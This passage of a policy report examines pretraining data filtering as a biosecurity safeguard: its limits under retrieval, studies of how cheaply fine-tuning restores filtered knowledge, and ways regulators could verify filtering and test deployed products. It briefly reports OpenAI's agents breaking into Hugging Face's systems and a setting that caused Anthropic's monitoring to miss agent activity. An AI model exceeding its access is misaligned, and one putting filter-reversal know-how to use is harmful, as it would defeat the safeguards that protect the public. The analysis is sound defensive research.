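To test whether filtering still limits a model that is given the missing information, the same researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone and trivial with the abstract. When given the abstracts, the filtered models did well, about as well as the unfiltered one.

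In the invented case, this result matters most to Deployer B, whose research assistant answers from a collection of scientific papers. If that collection covers the target domain, the filter gives the product little protection. Deployer A's chatbot has no such collection, although a visitor could paste text into the chat window.

Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject, did better than filtering when the model was given the relevant text. Models trained this way often failed to answer even when the text contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the strongest protection, but no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on the subject and gave it the relevant text.

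*Deep Ignorance* plays down the retrieval problem in a footnote, arguing that anyone who could give the model a search tool could also use the tool themselves, so the model would add little. Its lead author no longer accepts this argument, which he says he based too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). Although he can program, he gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, so he now expects a capable model to also help an attacker who has the right documents.

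Hosted services can also benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text. The researchers suggest that a provider could keep dual-use biology out of the model and put it in a separate database open only to vetted customers.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French even though its developers had selected English documents, because some of those documents quoted French phrases. Similarly, if a news article has two sentences on a pathogen, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep those sentences.

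*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a way to filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. A classifier flags tokens on the unwanted subject, and the developer excludes only those. The model either sees the flagged tokens as context without being trained to predict them, or sees a blank marker in their place. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of that size know too little about weapons for that knowledge to be measured, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

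Researchers measured the effect of filtering on medical ability as a slowdown in training. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 and token filtering one of more than 7,000. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exam benchmarks. In free-form answers to common health questions, the token-filtered model was correct about one-tenth as often as the unfiltered one, while the researchers saw no major loss on general instructions.

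The figure of 7,000 should be used carefully in a request for credit, because it measures how little medicine the model learned from the filtered data. Someone trying to restore that knowledge would train directly on medical text, and how much text they would need is a separate measurement.

### The same method on protein models

Developers of specialised biological models rely on filtering more than chatbot developers do, because they usually publish the weights. The developers of the genome model Evo 2, for example, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. After studying such models with Princeton and others, Scale AI warned that harmful knowledge may persist in their inner layers and that common techniques may bring it back. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson,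 gives Princeton's account of the same study.

That left open how much a filter had removed in the first place. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training protein language models with and without filters. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models train on words. Biologists use them to predict, among other things, how a mutation will affect a protein. The models in the study ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5% of the entries in the training data.

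Filtering made every model worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins but barely changed performance on other proteins. Only the two largest models got clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved on viral mutations by 0.196 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1, and the filtered ones by only 0.071. On other proteins, both groups improved by about the same amount.

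However, the effect differed greatly between viral families. Retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the loss in the largest model's ability to fill in viral sequences, and they were also the family that the unfiltered models handled best. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference to mutation prediction. A filter can only remove an ability that the unfiltered model would have had, so a weak effect can mean either that the filter missed data it was meant to remove or that the unfiltered model was never good at the task.

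### What it costs to undo a filter

Everything so far concerns models as their developers finished them. People who have the weights can train a model further on the subject that was filtered out, and published accounts differ on how well the model then learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its filtered models on 305 million tokens, two passes through the papers that had defined the target domain. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with only post-training safeguards. Earlier studies had generally undone those safeguards within a few hundred steps, while this attack ran for 10,000. A University of Oxford press release (2025) made a stronger claim, quoting co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

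Maiwald and colleagues describe the same experiment almost as a failure. They report that recovering the lost performance took 305 million tokens and that the computing would cost less than $100 today.

The original account does not support the word "recover". When the paper came out, O'Brien said that performance could improve but remained "well below the no-filtering baseline". The estimate of under $100 is therefore the price of running that attack, and the price of full recovery for those models is unknown. The estimate also depends on how one reads a sentence that gives 17 hours on two H200 processors (specialised AI chips) for "these attacks". Maiwald and colleagues take the 17 hours to cover all four fine-tuning runs, so one run costs about $50 at $5 per processor-hour. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost $170.

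Nobody in the dispute thinks that $50 or $170 would stop a determined person. *Deep Ignorance* itself says that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. It expects the data to be the obstacle. It cites the WMDP developers' report of spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and evaluations, and speculates that good fine-tuning data on a dangerous subject would cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

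The $200,000 is only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay, because it covers writing test questions as well as collecting papers, and WMDP covers subjects besides biology. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the money paid for experts' judgement about what to include. Once a suitable collection exists, the next person does not have to pay for it again. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy, but the researchers say the link between the effort spent on a dataset and its effectiveness is not well understood. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of data out of their estimates and acknowledge that some actors may lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

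The data argument mostly fails for proteins because the sequences are public. After fine-tuning on the withheld viral sequences, the filtered models matched the unfiltered ones on average. At 3 billion parameters, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, an older AI chip, and cost about $47 to $79. Fine-tuning made the models very slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

Text models can recover quickly too, depending on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on PubMed articles. The largest model needed only 0.10 million tokens, about as much text as a novel, to predict unseen PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering raised the figure to 0.23 million. In this replication, the method that gave a slowdown of thousands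 during pretraining roughly doubled the amount of fine-tuning text needed to reverse the filtering.

| Work | Model and removed subject | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Text, 6.9 billion parameters, proxy for biological weapons | 305 million tokens | Better at exam questions, but still well below the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Text, about 1 billion parameters, medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Level with the unfiltered model at predicting medical articles |
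| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion parameters, viruses | 12 to 20 H100-hours | Level with the unfiltered model at filling in viral sequences |

The two text experiments probably got different results partly because they measured different abilities. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and layout, but answering an exam question requires a particular fact. A regulator who reads that a filter "resists fine-tuning" or "falls to fine-tuning" should ask which ability the testers were trying to restore.

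Fine-tuning is more often done for ordinary purposes than to undo data filtering, but it can still restore some of what filtering removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, although it quickly wore away the effect of circuit breaking. Filtering held up less well in a protein model. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, it made up 63% of its original shortfall in predicting viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The model had learned the general task from the non-viral data, and some of that ability carried over to viruses. It still performed worse than an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

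Deployer C's clinical texts are closer to the target domain than Wikipedia but much further from it than virology papers. No one has published results showing how much filtered knowledge a model would regain from training on them. The amount of training is a poor guide, because even the 305 million tokens used in the deliberate attack were less than 0.1% of the original training text.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

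In the experiments, filtering consistently reduces performance on the target domain more in larger models, at least up to a few billion parameters. Unfiltered models improve quickly in that domain as they get larger and filtered ones do not, so the gap widens. It is less clear whether the gap also gets harder to close.

Maiwald and colleagues find that reversing the effect of filtering takes more compute in larger models. Restoring the ability to fill in one group of viral sequences took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. The fine-tuning needed also grew as a share of the original training, contrary to a finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Glarou and Jaggi also report the opposite trend. Their filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens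 at the smallest size and 0.10 million at the largest, so the amount needed fell more than tenfold as a share of pretraining.

Much of this disagreement comes from the units. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so the share rises whenever the number of tokens does. The text experiments gave larger models more data, so the share falls even if the number of tokens stays the same. Larger models also use more compute per token. A 3-billion-parameter protein model uses 4.1 times as much as a 650-million-parameter one, which by itself would raise the compute required from between 4.1 and 4.6 exaFLOPs to between 17 and 19. That is within the measured range, so the last increase in model size may not have required any more data.

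In both kinds of experiment, recovery therefore costs more money for larger models, mainly because they are more expensive to run. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a protein model 100 times larger than their biggest would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That might discourage a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter an organised group, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond a handful of models, each trained only once.

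### Why filtering suits facts better than tendencies

Filtering has worked less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of small models. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes more vulnerable to certain manipulative prompts than unfiltered models were. Both groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* also reports new tests of Maini and colleagues' models, in which the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better.

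The researchers hypothesize that biology turned out differently because facts about laboratory procedures are precise and appear in a small fraction of documents, so a model trained without those documents cannot easily guess them. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no special information. A model can be abusive with words it learned from novels and sports reports, and a few examples in a prompt may be enough to bring the behaviour out. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but no experiment has filtered both kinds of material from the same model's training data and compared the effects.

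In the medical experiments of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Ignorance of a subject therefore does not seem to make refusal harder to train, so the difficulty with filtering toxicity does not seem to carry over to filtering knowledge. Because the two kinds of filtering differ in this way, a developer's success with a biology filter is no evidence that its toxicity filter works.

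A capable model may also be able to infer precise knowledge that filtering removed. A reader who replied to O'Brien's announcement of the 2025 results argued that a model with good general physics and chemistry could work out how to build a bomb without having read about one, and that only removing physics and chemistry would prevent this. The reader granted that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention. As of autumn 2026, O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not keep working as models become more capable.

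### Other ways to intervene during training

A filtered model may be easy to restore because it has never learned anything about the subject either way, so a developer might also train against the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the text, and then used part of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. At about 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's medical knowledge took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after an established method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. General ability suffered little, and biology somewhat more. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters to about 20 times at 1 billion. However, 2 million tokens is still a small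 amount of text, and nobody has reported the method on a model of commercial size.

Training models on falsehoods has worked less well. For *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the proxy test. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology-related text helped the models guess.

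A different family of methods lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines it to a small, known group of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. Maiwald and colleagues trace the approach through work by Cloud and colleagues (2024), Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Roland and colleagues (2026). One training run then yields both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else, whereas filtering would need two runs. The approach may also cope better with labelling mistakes, because the model can learn to send unlabelled passages on the subject to the same parameters. If it works, the developer can also measure the effect of the deletion by testing the same model before and after it.

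### Larger models and what developers disclose

The open experiments use models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and evidence on commercial models comes mainly from the companies that sell them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful abilities. This partial reduction is of about the same order as the multiple-choice result in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien welcomed the agreement between the two teams but found it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

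The largest public example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the model's trial-and-error training tasks, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

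The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the text was removed from "mid-training", a later stage than the first pass over web data. If that is right, this was not strictly pretraining data filtering, and the model may have trained on a good deal of cyber material before the filter applied. Cyber material is also harder to filter cleanly than virology, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which the developer wants to keep. O'Brien thinks the scores look weak and that one could plausibly accuse the company of overselling its safety work. Still, Moonshot did report a comparison with an unfiltered version, which is the figure a regulator would most want to see.

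*Deep Ignorance* found that by mid-2025 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result. Some of this secrecy is justified, because attackers could use a list of the removed documents to find dangerous material. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its code and models but withheld the filtered documents, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their data and weights. This concern does not apply to the share of documents removed or the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models, which both teams published.

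## Checking that the filtering was done as claimed

The regulator in the invented case cannot confirm the claims in the developer's two pages by testing the model, because a small or poorly trained model also answers biology questions badly. The regulator needs evidence about the data and the training run. That evidence ranges from a sentence in a public document, which takes almost no effort to write, to a cryptographic record of the whole run, which researchers have demonstrated only on small models.

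### Model cards and written specifications

A model card is a short public document in which a developer describes a model's training, uses and limits. A sentence in it such as "we removed harmful content from the training data" proves only that the developer made the claim, although a false claim may have legal consequences. The sentence could be true even if the filter ran on only one dataset out of twenty, or removed pornography but left in material about pathogens. Outsiders often have little other evidence. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) notes that institutions may withhold both data and weights from auditors, leaving the public with a model card or remote access to the model.

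Disclosure has improved only a little since *Deep Ignorance* found developers' statements on filtering vague. Anthropic and Moonshot have published figures for the effect of their measures, but it is still unclear which training stages Moonshot filtered.

A written specification would settle that. *Deep Ignorance* defines the target domain, the rule for flagging a document, the classifier's training material and the share removed in each training phase, and explains what replaced the removed text. In the version that used a classifier in the final phase, the researchers replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. A regulator told only that the filter removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase would not know that the model was trained on extra text close to the target domain.

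A specification takes some staff time to write, and the developer can give sensitive parts, such as the list of terms, to the regulator in confidence. It shows what the developer meant to do, but the filter that ran may have been a different version, and the definition of the target may be too narrow. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) point out in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that people disagree about what counts as harmful. For example, a developer might want to remove racist text, but the model may need some of it to recognise racism. Hausenloy et al. would require developers to report their choices rather than impose one definition.

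An auditor who has the specification and the stored training data can run the filter again. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Those roughly 2,900 chip-hours would cost about $11,000 at the rate of roughly $4 per chip-hour implied by Maiwald and colleagues' estimates. If the second run flags many documents that the filter should have removed, the developer either skipped that data or used a different filter. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the same filter will miss the same documents twice.

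### Error rates on labelled documents

Developers can measure a filter's mistakes by running it on labelled documents. The most important figure for safety is the miss rate, the share of target documents that the filter lets through. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* missed 2%, so about 2,000 of every 100,000 target documents would stay in the corpus. The classifier read only what the blocklist had flagged, so it could not catch these documents, and it could let more through by wrongly clearing some that the blocklist had flagged.

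Labelling documents is the main cost of checking the filtering. *Deep Ignorance* used expert labels for the biology documents but a language model's labels for general text, so some labels may repeat that model's mistakes.

A low miss rate can mislead if the labelled documents differ from the training data. A filter that catches nearly every relevant scientific paper may miss the same information in a forum thread or a badly scanned book. The rate also depends on how strictly the developer set the classifier, so the regulator should ask for the rate at the setting used to filter the training data. Even then, the rate does not show which datasets the developer ran the filter on.

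### A random sample of the filtered data

An auditor can check the filtered data without relying on the filter's classifications by having someone read a random sample of the documents. If a fraction *p* of the documents is dangerous, the chance that *n* random draws include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if the auditor draws 300,000 documents and finds none that is dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous share is about 1 in 100,000. If the true share were any higher, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous document.

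In a corpus of 500 million documents, 1 in 100,000 is still 5,000 documents. Documents in the main training set of *Deep Ignorance* averaged about 1,200 tokens, so 5,000 of them would contain about 6 million tokens, sixty times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi used to undo their medical filter on one measure. The comparison is loose, because they gave the text to a finished model in concentrated form, and the same text scattered through pretraining would probably teach a model less. But a clean sample cannot rule out that much dangerous text, so it cannot show that the model lacks the knowledge.

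A clean sample may not show that the filter ran. If the unfiltered corpus contained only 2,000 dangerous documents, a sample of 300,000 would include 1.2 of them on average, and none about 30% of the time. The auditor can guard against this by also sampling the unfiltered data, if the developer kept it. Finding 30 dangerous documents in the unfiltered sample and none in the filtered one would suggest that the filter removed roughly 90% of them or more.

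Reading 300,000 documents at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person. Cutting the bound from 5,000 documents to 50 would mean reading 30 million. A language model could do the first reading, but it would miss some dangerous documents. If it recognised only 80% of them, the bound would rise from 5,000 to 6,250.

Sampling is more efficient where misses are likely. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 35 million documents, and in some versions the classifier returned many of them to the training data. If a sample of 300,000 returned documents contained no dangerous ones, an auditor could infer that at most about 350 of all the returned documents were dangerous. The sample would give no information about the 375 million documents that the blocklist never flagged.

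All these calculations assume that the auditor is sampling the data the developer actually used, but a dishonest developer could prepare a clean copy. Hausenloy and colleagues observe that data is harder to monitor than computing power because people can store and move it with very little hardware. They propose that developers above a certain threshold disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to an outside evaluator. This would give the auditor something to sample, but the auditor would still depend on the developer to hand over everything.

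Testing a finished model for traces of a particular document, known as membership inference, can neither reliably confirm nor refute that the developer used it, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that people who produce dangerous data should put "canary tokens" in it, which are strings that appear nowhere else. A model that reproduces the string was almost certainly trained on the data, but it may have been trained on the data even if it doesn't reproduce the string.

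### Assessors inside the developer

Someone who works with the developer's own systems is harder to deceive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices.

Two such assessments have taken place. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors.

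Charnock and colleagues want the assessors to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Their recommended minimum scope covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. It does not include pretraining data. In an appendix, they list training-data integrity as a possible extension but warn that it would require closer integration with the teams that build the model's capabilities.

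The closest part of their main proposal is inspecting training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises after pretraining. They argue that showing assessors a sample would do developers little harm, because this kind of data is mainly sensitive in bulk. The same could be true of pretraining data. An assessor could draw the random sample on the company's machines and leave the documents there, which would reduce the risk of leaking a ready-made collection of dangerous material.

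Assessors could also compare the specification with the code that ran, search the logs for datasets missing from the specification, and ask engineers what went wrong during the run. Such checks can uncover flaws like one described in METR's work at Anthropic, where changing a single software setting caused the company's systems to mislabel agent activity and made them much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A filter that skipped one data source because of a wrong setting would be similarly hard to discover from a written specification.

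This kind of checking is expensive. The OpenAI investigation was supposed to take two days, and its AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. Few organisations have qualified staff, and the developer must vet, equip and supervise them. For a developer like the one in the invented case, which gives its model away, hosting assessors may cost more than the regulatory credit is worth to its customers.

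An embedded assessment can also mislead if the assessors arrive after pretraining, because they must rely on records of the filtering, which may be incomplete. In the OpenAI investigation, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Staff may be guarded in front of outsiders, and assessors who stay for years may grow too close to their hosts. The contract can also limit what a report discloses. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. A regulator that receives an assessor's report should therefore ask what the assessor could see and what the developer could remove.

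Existing legal duties to admit auditors are not aimed at filtering. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the bill's safety-framework rules. This audit might cover a filter if the developer had included it in its framework.

### Proofs of what a model was trained on

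Embedded assessors still rely on records that the developer's staff could alter. Computational proofs are meant to link the finished weights to the training data so that the developer cannot misreport which data it used.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which argues for a public trust to manage training data, proposes that the developer save encrypted copies of the model at points during training and record which data it used between them. The trust would repeat some of the training steps and check that it got the same weights. Repeating all of them would mean training the model again. A developer might still cheat by starting from weights it had already trained on private data.

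Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called the general idea a "Proof-of-Training-Data" and looked for checks that need less computation. In their scheme, the developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. A model temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it, which helps the verifier tell whether the developer used a particular item.

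This works better for showing that data was used than that it was left out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes, among its questions for future research, how to prove that a developer did not use a given dataset, which is the proof a regulator wants for a filter. The Choi method also fails if the developer does not know all the data before training begins, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds that evidence of training on the declared data does not rule out training on undeclared data as well.

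Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a design called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes cryptographic commitments, which fix its dataset and weights without disclosing them, and a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data. For a biology filter, an auditor could get a reliable count of the documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist, without reading any of them.

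The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Liang and colleagues report that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, and they consider proving a full training run impractical for large language models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They start from regulators' current reliance on developers to report how much computing power they used, so they focus more on the amount of training than on the content of the data.

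Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving a model's test score instead. The developer locks in the weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This method could help with a hosted model whose weights are secret, but it gives no evidence about the training data. It adds little for the open-weight model in the invented case, because anyone can download that model and run the test.

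Liu and Sharma offer the most practical method so far for checking training data. As the model trains, their software records fingerprints of the weights before and after each step and of the data used in that step. It repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. It also signs each record and links it to the one before. Someone can later check whether a particular document was in the training data, and can still check that a document was absent if the developer releases only the final weights.

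In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system detected nearly all tampering large enough to matter as an attack. It made training at most 19% longer in the main multi-chip tests. At that rate, it would have added at most about $90,000 to the $476,000 computing contract for *Deep Ignorance*.

The working version is secure only if a developer cannot forge or alter the signing program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. The checks also match only exact text, so a regulator needs a copy of the dangerous document, and the checks would miss a paraphrase or translation. The developer also has to run the software during training, so the developer in the invented case cannot produce such a record for a model it has already released.

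Deployer C might eventually be able to prove that it trained only on its clinical texts, even if nobody can prove what data the original developer used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural starting point for training proofs, because some methods change only a small added component and leave the large base model fixed.

### How removed material can come back

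A developer may filter its pretraining data perfectly and still put the same knowledge into the model in other ways, most obviously through later training stages. The final phase of pretraining may contain a higher proportion of target material than the main phase, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also add data, and developers do not always catch problems there. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic screens its training environments for harmful incentives but acknowledges that it trained on some problematic ones before catching them.

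Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, is harder to trace because it need not come from a website or vendor. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a developer can generate it covertly, and that a model without its later safeguards could write dangerous material. They think the main danger comes from models outside any regulatory regime, since a model that lacks a capability should not be able to pass it on. The experiment with false biology papers suggested that even inaccurate synthetic text may matter.

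Developers also train models to imitate a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. If the stronger model's training data was not filtered, its answers could contain the removed knowledge in different words. The original documents would not appear in the training data, so neither searching for their exact text nor rerunning the filter on the pretraining corpus would detect that knowledge.

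A filter can also miss material because of its language or format. A blocklist of English terms may miss a page in Portuguese. A text filter does not check a photographed page or a diagram unless the developer first converts it to text. Code and data files can contain technical knowledge but few of the words a filter looks for. *Deep Ignorance* offers no evidence on images or languages other than English.

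| Route | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Later training stages | Which datasets did you use after the main pretraining phase, and did each go through the same filter at the same setting? |
| Reinforcement learning | Who checked the tasks and the reference answers for material from the target domain? |
| Synthetic data | Which model generated it, was that model filtered, and did you filter its output? |
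| Distillation | Did the model learn from another model's answers, and did any of the questions touch the target domain? |
| Other languages | Which languages does the training data contain, and what is the filter's miss rate in each? |
| Images | Did you convert text in images and scanned pages so that the filter could read it? |
| Code and data files | Did the filter cover these, and how did it recognise relevant content? |

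One set of answers from the developer would serve all three applications. If the developer does not know whether a later dataset went through the filter, the regulator should treat that dataset as unfiltered. Deployer C must answer the same questions about its own fine-tuning, which it can do without the developer's help because it holds the clinical texts.

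## Testing the effect in the system as deployed

The regulator can find out how much harmful help the products of Deployers A, B and C give only by testing those products. Even a perfect record of the filtering run would not contain this information.

Official guidance covers parts of such a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) asks developers of advanced models to state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they are strong enough, plan regular reassessment, and judge whether all this is enough. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the EU, explains how outside evaluators should run automatically scored tests, but does not cover safeguard testing. The draft announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark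 Evaluations* (January 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, covers similar tests and includes deployers in its intended audience. None of this guidance is written for deployers seeking credit for someone else's filter, so a regulator would have to assemble its own procedure from these parts.

### Fixing the harm, the proxy and the product

The assessor starts by writing down the harm in enough detail to test for it. "Biological misuse" is too vague. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer could argue that its chatbot's safeguards keep misuse rare. The attacker in that case is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Results for this novice are weak evidence about a trained virologist, who needs less help and would ask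 different questions.

Assessors can't ask for real weapons instructions, because a successful test would produce them. They need harmless tasks that draw on similar knowledge. If the tasks fall outside what the developer removed, the filtered and unfiltered products will do equally well, and a working filter will look useless. If the tasks come from the same source as the filter, the test will overstate the filter's effect. *Deep Ignorance* took both its blocklist and its test questions from the WMDP project, which was a sensible way to find out whether filtering can work at all. But for a decision about credit, someone who knows the target domain and has not seen the blocklist should write the tasks, and keep them private so that nobody trains on them.

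The assessor then freezes the deployed configuration. For Deployer A, this means the exact weights, the furniture shop's written instructions and the settings that control how the model generates text. Deployer B must also hand over a dated copy of its library, because adding to the library during the test would change the product being tested. NAAIMES warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one compresses the weights or limits how much text the model can read at once. Such a fault in the filtered product would lower its score, and the drop would look like an effect of the filter. The guidance suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

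The assessor should freeze the configuration that the deployer will run if it gets the credit. If Deployer A wants to drop an output classifier because the developer filtered the data, the assessor should test the chatbot without the classifier. Deployer C publishes its model's weights, so the assessor should also test the model outside the hospital software.

### The missing comparison model

To measure the filter's effect, the assessor needs to compare the product with a version that runs on an unfiltered model. Developers do not normally supply such a model, and deployers cannot afford to train one. A regulator can ask the developer to lend an otherwise identical unfiltered model under secure conditions, accept a similar public model instead, or drop the comparison and limit what the product may do.

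The twin is the best comparison where one exists, and Moonshot had something close to one for its Kimi model. But the twin is the more dangerous of the two models, so the developer would probably keep it on its own machines and have assessors work there. Deployer B would then have to bring its library to the developer, and Deployer C would have to bring its discharge letters, which hospitals may not be free to share.

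A developer that lends the twin can also influence the result. A twin that had more training, or no training in refusals, would complete more tasks and make the filter look more effective. Clymer and colleagues use an assistant trained to answer every request as their baseline, which suits their aim of measuring all the safeguards together. If the assessor used such a baseline for Deployer A, the filter would get credit for refusal training too. The twin should therefore have had the same training as the released model, apart from the filter.

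Assessors can check for general differences between the two versions with control tasks, such as questions about deliveries, on which both should score about the same. Maiwald and colleagues used non-viral proteins as controls and tested statistically whether any difference stayed within a narrow margin.

A developer that can't afford a full-size twin could train a small filtered model and a small unfiltered one, but a filter's effect changes with model size by an uncertain amount. As the protein models grew, the filtered ones improved at predicting viral mutations only 13% to 60% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% interval). A projection from a small pair to a commercial model would be at least that uncertain. Methods that confine dangerous knowledge to removable parameters would provide a full-size twin, but a developer has to choose them before training starts.

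An assessor can use a public stand-in for the unfiltered model without anyone's permission, but its size, training data and fine-tuning all differ from the filtered model's, and each difference affects the result. Suppose Deployer A's chatbot completes 50 of 200 tasks. Compared with a stand-in that completes 80, the filter seems to have cut successes by about 38%. Compared with one that completes 150, the cut seems to be about 67%. A deployer free to choose would pick the most dangerous stand-in, so the assessor should choose the stand-ins, test several models of similar general ability, and count only the smallest reduction. The stand-ins may also have been filtered. Maiwald and colleagues describe pretraining filters as widely used in production models, and comparing one filtered model with another would hide much of the effect.

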